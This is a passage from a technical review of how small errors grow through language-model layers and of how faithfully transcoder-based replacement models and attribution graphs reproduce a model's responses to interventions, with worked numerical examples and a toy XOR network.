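Doubling $R$ halves the bound. In experiments, normalization lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent, and the best-performing models had exponents close to zero, the boundary between convergence and instability. In untrained attention, normalization also kept the largest stretch from increasing with the number of tokens.

An ordinary language model doesn't get the full benefit of normalization, because the stream carries its disturbance past that step. The corresponding bound for one of its components is roughly $1 + \gamma A/R$, where the 1 is not divided by $R$. With $\gamma = \eta = 1$, $A = 20$ and $R = 100$, a step of the looped model shrinks every disturbance to at most 0.21 of its length, while the bound for the ordinary component is 1.2. Exponents near zero in looped models are therefore weak evidence about ordinary ones, and Farid's whole-network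 exponents of 0.58 and above 1.1 are clearly positive.

### A disturbance followed from the first layer

*Chaos in reason* also made small changes to one token's embedding and tracked the resulting difference through the network. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle, and shrank in the last layers. The paper interprets the plateau as the stage where the model mixes information from the context, and the final shrinking as the model committing to a prediction.

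In the plateau, the difference was proportional to its starting size. The fitted exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 means exact proportionality. This exponent describes how the difference in the plateau scales with the starting difference, not how fast differences grow, so it is not a Lyapunov exponent. A network that doubles every disturbance and one that multiplies every disturbance by 2,000 would both have an exponent of 1.

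The result shows that a linear approximation works for disturbances of this size, so Jacobians can predict how they grow. The proportionality failed at the smallest sizes because rounding in 16-bit arithmetic produced differences as large as the disturbance. It may also fail for errors as large as those of natural language autoencoders, a size this experiment did not test.

### Why another study found the opposite pattern

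Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found that disturbances mostly converge in shallow layers and diverge in deep ones. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 40 layers and showed results for the sentence "Cats are animals". At layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, they changed one number in one token's state, either by 0.01 or by 1% of its value, and compared the next layer's output with the undisturbed output. They divided the change in each output number by the original change and called the logarithm of this ratio a quasi-Lyapunov exponent, treating positive values as divergence.

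This measure can indicate convergence even when the disturbance as a whole grows. Suppose a change of 0.01 in one number changes each of a token's 5,120 numbers by 0.001 in the next layer. Each change is a tenth of the original, so every number counts as convergent. But the total length of the disturbance is now $0.001 \times \sqrt{5120}$, or about 0.07, seven times the original. The shallow convergence that Li and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the early growth in *Chaos in reason*, which tracks the total size.

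The two studies also introduced their disturbances at different points. Li and colleagues made a new change at each layer they tested and measured its effect one layer later. In *Chaos in reason*, a disturbance that reaches the last layers has already passed through all the earlier ones, which may have turned it toward directions that the last layers shrink. A new change to a single number may lie partly in directions that those layers stretch.

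These differences do not fully explain the deep divergence. If even half of a token's 5,120 numbers changed by more than the original 0.01, the disturbance would become more than 50 times longer in one layer. Rounding might account for some of this if the model ran in 16-bit precision. In the common bfloat16 format, neighboring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, which is more than the original change. Rounding errors would grow with depth, since Li and colleagues found that the states lengthen by about 32% per layer up to layer 9 and by about 8% per layer after that. The experiment used one example sentence and altered few numbers, so it can't establish how deep layers behave in general.

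A second experiment in the same study is closer to a causal account that is slightly wrong everywhere. Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of the values in every layer's output to zero, and accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. If the values followed a bell curve, this would change each state by about 0.8% of its length. The drop in accuracy is evidence against strong damping, but exponential growth isn't needed to explain it, because forty errors of 0.8% in the same direction would add up to about a third of the state's length without any amplification.

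### How many directions grow

Random disturbances can shrink in the last layers even if a network stretches its most sensitive direction a thousandfold, because a random disturbance lies mostly in other directions. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how unevenly networks distribute the stretch. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers and computed the effective rank of the product from its singular values $\sigma_i$:

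$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The effective rank is 1 if the network passes on only one direction, and 4,096 if it stretches all 4,096 directions equally. Llama 3.1 8B's effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Gemma's was 5.9 over 42 layers. OLMo's was about 326 before training and 42 afterward, so training produced most of the concentration.

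Suppose a network stretches seven directions by 1,000 and flattens the other 4,089. A disturbance in a random direction then typically grows by $1000 \times \sqrt{7/4096}$, or about 41. The worst-case growth is about 24 times larger, so a test with random disturbances would greatly underestimate it.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive to the end in Llama. The effective rank doesn't fully support this, because it squares the singular values and so gives little weight to all but the largest. If the network in the example left the other 4,089 directions at their original length instead of flattening them, the effective rank would rise only from 7 to 7.1. Multiplying every singular value by 1,000 wouldn't change the effective rank at all, so a low effective rank doesn't limit how far an error can grow.

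The study also shows why eigenvalues can mislead. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it maps onto itself. In Llama's middle layers, only 17% to 30% of eigenvalues have a size above 1, which suggests damping. But consider a layer that acts on two coordinates as

$$(x, y) \mapsto (0.5x + 10y,\; 0.5y).$$

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ is non-normal. Both of its eigenvalues are 0.5, yet it turns the nudge $(0, 1)$ into $(10, 0.5)$, which is about ten times as long. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each layer's Jacobian while keeping its eigenvalues. In Llama, the effective rank of the product of these Jacobians rose from 7.1 to 45.4, and in the trained models the size of the product fell by several orders of magnitude. Much of the amplification therefore comes from non-normality, which can't be detected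 from the eigenvalues alone.

Fernando and Guitchounts computed each Jacobian with a single token in the context, so their results leave out the growth that occurs when attention spreads a disturbance to other tokens. They also took the eigenvalues from Jacobians averaged over the samples. Ostrow and colleagues show that averaging can greatly change a Jacobian's singular values, because layers respond differently in different contexts.

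### Growth across layers and across generated tokens

Much of the evidence for chaos in language models comes from generation, in which a model repeatedly adds a token to its text and takes the result as its next input. Each step includes a complete pass through the layers, so a disturbance can grow from token to token even if it shrinks within each pass.

*Chaos in reason* compared pairs of generated texts whose prompts had slightly different embeddings. The model always chose its most probable token, so sampling added no randomness. At first both runs usually produced the same tokens, and the difference between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then the difference changed one token choice, and the two texts separated quickly. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern. Because the separation came in jumps, exponential curves fitted it poorly, so *Chaos in reason* also measured sensitivity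 by the number of tokens before the texts first differed.

They then limited attention to a window of recent tokens. When the window held only the current token, the texts never separated. The texts separated almost at once with very small windows and after a delay with large ones. With intermediate windows they stayed identical, because the altered prompt moved out of reach before it could change a token. The layers' weights were the same in all runs, so the differences in sensitivity came from how much of the earlier text the model could use.

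The feedback loop in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* makes the separation between depth and generation explicit. The model reads the average of the token embeddings, weighted by its own predicted probabilities, in place of a chosen token. For models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the derivative of one step is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\, J,$$

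where $J$ is the Jacobian of the whole transformer, $T$ is the sampling temperature, and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities. Only $J$ describes growth across layers. The covariance depends on how closely the candidate tokens compete: with two candidates, it is about 25 times larger at 50% each than at 99% and 1%.

Adding a fixed vector to a middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B could make the loop more sensitive, and most of the added growth came from this competition between tokens. Changing the temperature or the strength of the added vector moved the same model between repeating text and chaos. A chaotic loop is therefore not evidence that the model's layers amplify errors strongly.

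The distinction affects how reliably a model's output can be reproduced. Changing only how requests were grouped into batches, which alters rounding, changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Growth across layers matters for a causal account of a single prediction. Growth across tokens also matters if the account has to predict a long answer, because one wrongly predicted token changes the input to every later prediction.

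### The directions in which explanations err

For an explanation, the relevant disturbances are the fresh errors in the earlier recursion. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the fresh error at layer $\ell$, and small enough for a linear approximation, its contribution to the error after $n$ layers is

$$J_{n-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1}\,\varepsilon_\ell,$$

with the Jacobians taken along the path of the real model from its correct state at that point, if the account's state is close to it. None of these studies computed $\varepsilon_\ell$ for an actual explanation. Farid searched for the most stretched direction, *Chaos in reason* followed small changes to an embedding, and Li and colleagues changed single numbers. Fernando and Guitchounts described the whole range of directions without identifying the ones in which an explanation would be wrong.

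Ostrow and colleagues compared how much disturbances grew along several kinds of direction in four open models. Disturbances along the main directions of the Jacobian lens grew more than those along random directions, as did disturbances along principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. In Qwen3-14B, disturbances along principal components after the fifth grew as much as those along the corresponding lens directions. If an explanation gets a model's most variable features slightly wrong, its error may therefore grow more than tests with random disturbances suggest. Growth also fell off more steeply from one lens direction to the next in Qwen3-14B than in the other models, which Ostrow and colleagues take as a sign that larger models may be more stable.

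Variance is still a poor guide to growth in general. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favored by the Jacobian lens can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance in a model's states. Suppose a direction carries 0.01% of the variance, and the later layers stretch it by a factor of 1,000 without stretching or shrinking any other direction. The component along this direction is typically 1% as large as the rest of the state before those layers and ten times as large after them. An explanation that omitted only this direction would reproduce 99.99% of the variance but miss most of what reaches the output.

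Researchers could directly test how an explanation's errors grow by inserting them into the model, layer by layer, and comparing their growth with that of random errors of the same length. Replacement models make this test possible because researchers can calculate their errors at every layer.

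## A replacement model that matches every activation but drifts when disturbed

Replacement models are causal accounts that researchers can run alongside the original model and compare with it at every layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group at Anthropic builds them by swapping a model's MLPs for sparse, interpretable networks. The group then traces how the parts of those networks affect one another on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic offered to the public.

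One version of the replacement model matches the original's activations exactly at every layer on the chosen prompt. Ameisen's group also disturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects, which tests the accuracy claim directly.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Single neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder receives the same input as the MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output using many more units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as the word "digital" or the first letter of an acronym.

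In an ordinary transcoder, a feature writes only to the output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, it can also write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream that layer $\ell$'s features read, their activations are

$$a_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_\ell x_\ell).$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions of all features up to that layer:

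$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{\text{dec}}_{k\to\ell}\, a_k.$$

Training minimizes the squared distance between these predictions and the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The transcoder always receives the real model's states during training, so it never trains on inputs altered by its own earlier errors.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its error was about 21.7%. If these are ratios of squared lengths, as is usual, the typical error was about 34% as long as the MLP output in the 18-layer model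 and 47% as long in Haiku.

### Running the model without its MLPs

The full replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output and keeps the original attention and normalization. The transcoder's features therefore read a residual stream that already contains errors from earlier layers. The error recursion applies to this model because each layer starts from the model's own previous prediction. Ameisen et al. point out that these inputs differ from the ones used in training and that errors can compound across layers.

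For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To exclude tokens that are trivial to predict, the researchers chose prompts on which the original was correct but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Agreement increased with the number of features and was higher than with ordinary transcoders or with the model's own neurons after removing weak activations.

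On half of these prompts, the account predicts a different word from the model it describes. This is poor support for a claim of bounded error, but it doesn't measure how quickly the errors grew. If the original model gives its top word a probability of 45% and the next 40%, a small error in the final state can reverse their order.

### Correcting every error on one prompt

To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. They then run the transcoder version with three changes:

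- Attention keeps the recorded patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one.
- Normalization divides by the recorded denominators instead of computing new ones.
- At every token and layer, the model adds the recorded difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

On that prompt, every corrected activation and every output score equals the original model's. Freezing attention and normalization leaves the features' own thresholds as the only nonlinear steps, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows, and the researchers prune it to the parts that most affect the output.

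The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no incoming arrows because nothing in the account explains them. The group's replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. When a request for malware was written in garbled capitals, almost all nodes at the garbled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

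### Why an exact match is uninformative

The activations match exactly however good or bad the transcoder is. For example, if a transcoder always outputs zero, the error term at each layer is the MLP's entire output, and the local replacement model still equals the original at every layer. A reader could detect this extreme case from the graph, which would contain no features, but not from the activations.

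A disturbance separates the two models. Let $M$ be the MLP, $T$ an ordinary transcoder and $x$ the recorded input, so the error term is $M(x) - T(x)$. If the input changes by $\delta$, the local replacement produces $T(x+\delta) + M(x) - T(x)$, while the original produces $M(x+\delta)$. The difference is

$$\big[T(x+\delta) - T(x)\big] - \big[M(x+\delta) - M(x)\big] \approx (J_T - J_M)\,\delta,$$

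where $J_T$ and $J_M$ are the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. The size of the original reconstruction error has dropped out. All that matters is whether the transcoder's output changes in the same way as the MLP's.

For example, suppose the MLP computes $3x$ and the recorded input is 1. A transcoder that always outputs 2.99 has an error of 0.01 at that input, but its output stays the same when the input is disturbed. A transcoder that computes $3x - 1$ has an error of 1, but once the correction adds 1 to its output, it matches the MLP at every input.

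The problem is easiest to see when an error term carries meaningful information. In the earlier example about Japan's currency, suppose the transcoder misses part of the information about the country and the error term supplies it. If a researcher replaces Japan with Mexico at an earlier layer, the real MLP would update that information. But the error term stays fixed, so it still adds the information about Japan.

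Ameisen and colleagues call the degree to which the two models respond alike "mechanistic faithfulness". They compare the local replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it farther away. This comparison slightly overstates how well the local replacement matches the original model, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right derivative at that point, and the correction does not ensure this.

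The mismatch carries over from layer to layer. Write $r_\ell$ for the change that a disturbance causes in the replacement's state, and $D_\ell$ for the difference between that change and the original's. Leaving out attention and normalization, and again using ordinary transcoders,

$$D_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_M)\,D_\ell + (J_T - J_M)\,r_\ell.$$

This has the same form as the earlier error recursion, with the second term as the fresh error. But here the fresh error is proportional to the disturbance, so it is zero on the undisturbed prompt, however wrong the transcoder's derivatives are.

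### Disturbing both models

To measure this drift, the researchers disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement at a single token, keeping attention patterns fixed in both. They tried three kinds of disturbance. The first adds the vector that a feature uses to read the residual stream, and the replacement is most sensitive to this kind of change. The second adds a random direction, which may have little effect on either model. The third changes a feature in an earlier layer, which the researchers consider closest to the changes that occur naturally.

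At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones to get the disturbance's net effect in each model. They then compared the two effects by cosine similarity and normalized squared error.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. With other starting layers and kinds of disturbance, the cosine at the next layer ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8. The discrepancies compounded significantly over later layers. The direction of the effect gradually became less accurate, while the error in its size could be, in the paper's word, "catastrophic".

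If the squared error is relative to the effect in the original model, it equals

$$1 + s^2 - 2sc,$$

where $c$ is the cosine and $s$ is the length of the replacement's effect divided by the length of the original's. At $c = 0.8$ and $s = 1$ this gives 0.4, so the two reported figures are consistent with a replacement that gets the size of the effect right and the direction wrong by about 37 degrees. The discrepancy is then 63% as long as the real effect. An account that predicted no effect at all would score 1. If the cosine stayed at 0.8 but the replacement's effect became three times too long, the score would be 5.2, much worse than predicting nothing.

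Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but their responses to disturbances were about the same or slightly worse in direction and worse in size. This is strong evidence against inferring accuracy under intervention from accuracy on ordinary states. Features in larger transcoders tend to be more specific, so a disturbance may push them across their thresholds more easily, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

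Ordinary transcoders gave similar cosines. Their squared error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but for the largest transcoders the discrepancies accumulated slightly faster over several layers. Squared error depends on the size of the disturbance, so for this comparison the researchers scaled each disturbance to change the next layer by a fixed proportion.

Fresh errors at each layer can make the replacement's effects gradually diverge in direction from the original's without any amplification, so these results do not imply that the 18-layer model itself amplifies disturbances strongly. Suppose a disturbance of length 1 passes unchanged through the residual stream, and each layer responds by adding a change of length 0.3 in a new perpendicular direction. If the replacement's responses have the right length but a cosine of only 0.3 with the real ones, the total effects in the two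 models have a cosine of 0.94 after one layer and 0.67 after ten. Inserting the replacement's fresh errors into the original model, as suggested earlier, would separate the effect of those errors from that of amplification.

### Frozen normalization

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the large errors in size. In the original model, normalization limits how much a large disturbance changes the next component's input. Suppose a disturbance of length 10 is added perpendicular to a residual stream vector of the same length. The disturbed vector has length 14.1, so the original model divides by a denominator 41% larger. The local replacement model keeps the old denominator and passes on a disturbance 41% too strong.

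The replacement also passes on disturbances that point along the vector, whereas the original's normalization would remove them. These excesses can compound across layers. If each layer made the effect of a disturbance 10% longer than it should be, the effect would be about 2.6 times its correct length after ten layers.

This explanation is plausible, and one could test it by letting the replacement recompute its denominators. But it is incomplete, because the researchers froze normalization the same way for transcoders of every size, and the larger ones still did worse. It also doesn't make the attribution graph an accurate causal account. The graph describes the model with frozen denominators, so errors from freezing them are errors in the account.

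Frozen attention has the opposite effect on the measured drift. Because the researchers also froze it in the original model, the comparison leaves out any disturbance that changes which tokens the model attends to. The account cannot predict such changes. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose among three dates for the end of World War II. The graph showed that the model copied the letter of the correct option, but not how it identified that option, because this happened through attention.

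### Interventions that agree with the graphs

Many interventions in the same paper gave the expected results despite the compounding errors, but those interventions usually test only a single short chain of causes, and only coarsely.

For example, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 + 59 shows one route that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size estimate was unaffected, and the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final digit of 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer each intervention would affect, but did not predict the exact number.

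The procedure also made confirmation more likely. The researchers usually changed several related features at once, tried different ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. Removing features often did not change the output, so they had to reverse or amplify them. In a graph about completing an acronym, reversing a feature for the letter A barely affected the answer, and only a change five times as strong had a clear effect. The group acknowledges that this validation is very coarse and that the graphs' predictions are much finer than what the interventions test.

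In a more systematic test, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts over a range of three layers and recorded how much later features changed. Across pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence and the measured effect had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. Few pairs had a large predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

Like the rank correlation for the tuned lens, this figure does not depend on the size of the effects. It also does not reflect whether they were positive or negative. The paper explains that part of the agreement is almost guaranteed when attention is fixed. If feature A writes directly to feature B, removing A must reduce B's input by nearly the amount in the graph, because the researchers calculated that amount from the same weights. The informative cases are the indirect effects, in which A changes B and B then changes C, but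 the figure of 0.72 combines these with the direct effects.

Shorter paths may also limit how much errors compound. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, paths from a prompt token to the output averaged 2.3 steps in the graph from a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in the graph from ordinary transcoders. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a path can be short because the transcoder skipped steps that the model takes.

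Ameisen's group therefore treats attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses, each of which needs its own intervention on the original model. This is reasonable, and the short-range results suggest that many of the hypotheses will be right. But the interventions are needed because the local replacement has no known error bound across layers. If it had one, researchers could rely on its predictions within that bound without testing each one.

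### Tests of other replacement models

Replacement models can match the original model's outputs much more closely. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents store and retrieve facts about a user. They built replacement models from ordinary transcoders for four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On 150 prompts per model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 97.3% to 98.7% of the time. The average KL divergence, calculated over 100 candidate tokens, was between 0.0004 and 0.0026.

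These figures are not comparable with the 50% for the 18-layer model, because the prompts were much more constrained. In one of the three tasks, the model only had to choose whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact. Mao and colleagues also don't specify whether they added the error terms back for this test. If they did, and kept attention and normalization fixed, near-perfect agreement would follow from the construction.

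They also removed features to find out which ones mattered. In the 4-billion-parameter model, removing ten features from the circuit for extracting facts changed the probability of the chosen token by about 70 percentage points more than removing random features did. They describe these as interventions on the replacement model, so the result shows that the replacement depends on those features, not that the original model would respond by the same amount.

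Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply a similar analysis to an image generator in *DifFRACT*. They trained 32 transcoders for the schnell version of FLUX.1, which turns noise into an image in four steps. The transcoders cover the separate image and text MLPs in the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks. As in the language models, a local replacement with frozen attention, frozen normalization denominators and added error terms reproduces the original exactly on one input. Each graph explains one feature at one of the four steps, not the whole image.

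To test the graphs, Mazur and colleagues changed selected features while the model generated images. The transcoder replaced only the MLP that contained the feature, and the rest of the original model ran as usual. In ten of these experiments, human annotators compared images with and without the change, without knowing which was which. Changing features chosen from a graph corrected the model's habitual choice of color more often than changing the target feature alone. This is evidence of how the original model responds to a change, including the effects of all the later blocks that the graphs leave out. But judgments of color are coarse, and they can match a graph's prediction even when the graph is wrong about most of the intermediate states.

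In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the outputs and responses of transcoders with those of an alternative that keeps the MLP's own neurons but sets all except the few dozen most active to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, zeroing neurons alone worked badly. After they trained a single linear map to correct the output, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was lower than with transcoders, even though the reconstruction error was still substantially higher. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions. A replacement can therefore match the original's activations more closely but its predictions less closely, because errors in some directions barely affect the predictions.

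They then compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs at single layers by flattening each matrix into a vector and taking the cosine. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was only about 0.3, and other layers gave similar results. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely copied a single neuron. The Jacobian of the remaining features alone had a cosine of about 0.05 with the MLP's.

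At a cosine of 0.3, even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian misses 91% of the squared norm of the MLP's Jacobian, since $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$. For small disturbances in random directions, the average squared error in the predicted response is therefore at least 91% of the average squared response. The error may be smaller for disturbances along important features. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only these first-order responses, not interventions, and their main results concern ordinary transcoders.

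This mismatch is compatible with the cosine of 0.8 in the 18-layer model if that comparison used residual stream states. The residual stream carries the disturbance itself to the next layer in both models, so the effects partly agree whatever the transcoder does. If the layer's response in each model is perpendicular to the disturbance and 63% as long, and the two responses have a cosine of 0.3, the total effects have a cosine of 0.8. The figures come from different models, so this is only an illustration. Still, an apparently good match one layer later is weak evidence that the transcoder reproduces what the MLP does.

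| Test | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement of the 18-layer model's MLPs (Ameisen and colleagues) | Same top token on 50% of selected prompts | Outputs |
| Qwen3 replacement models (Mao and colleagues) | Same top token on 97.3–98.7% of prompts | Outputs |
| Reduced MLPs with a trained linear map (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Lower KL divergence than transcoders | Outputs |
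| Feature changes in FLUX.1 (Mazur and colleagues) | Better color correction with graph-selected features | Response to change, judged from the final image |
| Predicted influence and feature removal (Ameisen and colleagues) | Spearman correlation of 0.72 | Ranking of responses to change |
| Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Cosine of about 0.3 | Response to tiny changes at one layer |
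| Equal disturbances to the original and the local replacement (Ameisen and colleagues) | Cosine of about 0.8 after one layer, worse later | Response to change across layers |

### Training transcoders to respond correctly

A transcoder can learn the wrong derivatives even when the function is simple. In the preliminary note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. With varied training data, the transcoder learned the correct solution, which treats each coordinate separately. Olah then made about 5% of the data copies of a single point $p$, which has 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that responded to $p$ and produced the whole output for it. Using one active feature for $p$ instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty.

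Such a feature can be exact at $p$ but respond inaccurately to small changes in the input. Suppose it computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the result to the first three outputs. At $p$ this gives 1 in each, which is correct. If the first input rises to 1.1, only the first output should rise, but the transcoder raises all three by 0.1. The normalized squared error of its response is 2, twice the error of predicting no change.

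Olah proposes penalizing the squared difference between the two Jacobians during training. Computing the full matrices would take a lot of computation, so the method multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same value on average. In the toy problem, this removed the memorizing feature and left the others only slightly distorted.

Olah thinks perfect agreement may not be desirable. A network can spread one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts. The MLP's Jacobian should then have one large singular value for the active concept and nine small ones for the rest. An interpretable account could ignore the small ones. But they would have to be about as large as the main one to explain a cosine of 0.3. Ignoring them also weakens the claim that the account is accurate, because a disturbance in those directions still changes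 the real model's output.

Matching Jacobians would reduce the new error that each layer adds under a small disturbance, but it would not change how much later layers amplify that error. Larger disturbances could also activate features that are inactive on ordinary text, and a penalty that compares derivatives only at ordinary states does not constrain what those features do.

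## A transcoder that reconstructs the output and gets the steps wrong

A replacement model can match every layer's output and still leave out a step of the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, by Georg Lange and colleagues, shows this with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew its steps, and trained the transcoder to imitate it. The transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but it did in one step what the network did in two.

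### A network with two known steps

The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either $+1$ (true) or $-1$ (false), and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the answer is true for 4 of the 16 possible input combinations.

There is no attention, only two MLP layers with residual connections. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

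The second layer has one neuron, which reads their sum:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Each of these nine quantities has its own coordinate in the residual stream.

When $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, and $d=1$, both $e$ and $h$ are $\text{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are $\text{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. The sum is 2, so $i = 1$ and the answer is true. If $d$ changes to $-1$, then $h$ falls to 0, the sum is 1, and $i = 0$.

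### The lookup table

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. When the sparsity penalty was strong enough, no second-layer feature ever activated. The reconstruction stayed perfect because the first-layer features also wrote the second layer's output.

Eight of the first-layer features were in use, and they worked as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four true inputs and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer together. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the corresponding outputs.

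A simplified feature, with weights chosen for illustration, shows how one step can do the work of two:

$$t = \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3).$$

On the input above, $t = 4 - 3 = 1$. Flipping any of the four inputs lowers the sum by 2, so $t$ is 0 in the other 15 cases. Four features like this, one for each case where $i$ is true, give the correct $i$ without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

An ordinary transcoder trained on the same network also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its second-layer features read only the intermediate results, as the real neuron does. Nothing guaranteed this, since the residual stream still holds the original inputs and the features could have read those instead.

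Olah argued that transcoders can't differ much from the real mechanism, because they have to match the real residual stream after every step. By analogy, two sorting algorithms whose memory matches after every operation are probably the same algorithm. In the toy network, however, a cross-layer transcoder can match the state after each layer without following the same steps. It computes both states from the original input instead of computing the second from the first.

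### Breaking the connection between the layers

Removing the real second-layer neuron destroys the answer, because nothing else writes to $i$. The transcoder has no active feature in that layer, so its account doesn't predict this effect.

One could defend the account by saying that a first-layer feature that writes to the second layer's output represents work the second layer does. Cross-layer transcoders are partly meant to allow this. In a real model, several consecutive layers may each add to the same feature independently, as if they were one large MLP, and the transcoder can describe them with a single feature. Removing one of those layers would also remove part of the output.

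For this reason, Lange and colleagues recommend breaking the connection between the layers, so that the later layer no longer receives the earlier layer's output, instead of removing a neuron. The model should still produce the result if the layers contribute independently, but fail if the later layer depends on an intermediate result from the earlier one.

In the worked example, suppose someone sets $e$ to 0 after the first layer. The real network then computes $i = \text{ReLU}(0+1-1) = 0$, so its answer changes to false. In the lookup table, the first-layer feature has already written 1 to $i$, so the answer remains true. The lookup table is now off by 1, the full difference between true and false, although it was exact at both layers on every ordinary input.

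After the first layer, $e+f+g+h$ is 2 on true inputs and at most 1 on the others, so an affine lens can already separate the two answers. A good lens reading is therefore equally compatible with the real computation and the lookup table, and would not reveal the missing step.

### Why sparsity favors the shortcut

On the worked input, an account with the correct steps needs three active features, one each for $e$, $h$ and $i$, but a single lookup feature can write all three values. If training limits only the number of active features, the lookup feature's additional outputs don't count toward the limit.

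The training loss for many cross-layer transcoders also penalizes the length of the vectors that a feature writes, but it usually measures the length after joining the feature's vectors for all layers into one. A single feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers therefore has a penalty of $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features that each write one such vector have a total penalty of $N$. For 25 layers, the penalties are 5 and 25. In the toy network, the penalty is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, for the lookup feature and 3 for the three correct features together.

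This comparison covers only the true inputs. On false inputs, the trained transcoder had two or three active features, although the network has at most one active neuron. This may be partly because Lange and colleagues standardized the outputs before training, which turns a zero into a nonzero value that the transcoder has to produce. The penalty favors shortcuts, but it doesn't fully explain the particular table the transcoder learned.

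Lookup tables also become much larger as problems grow. A network that computes the AND of ten XORs needs 21 neurons in this design, but a table needs an entry for each of the 1,024 inputs that make the output true. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger problems. A transcoder for a language model might still use them for combinations that are common in its training text, since rare combinations contribute little to the average error.

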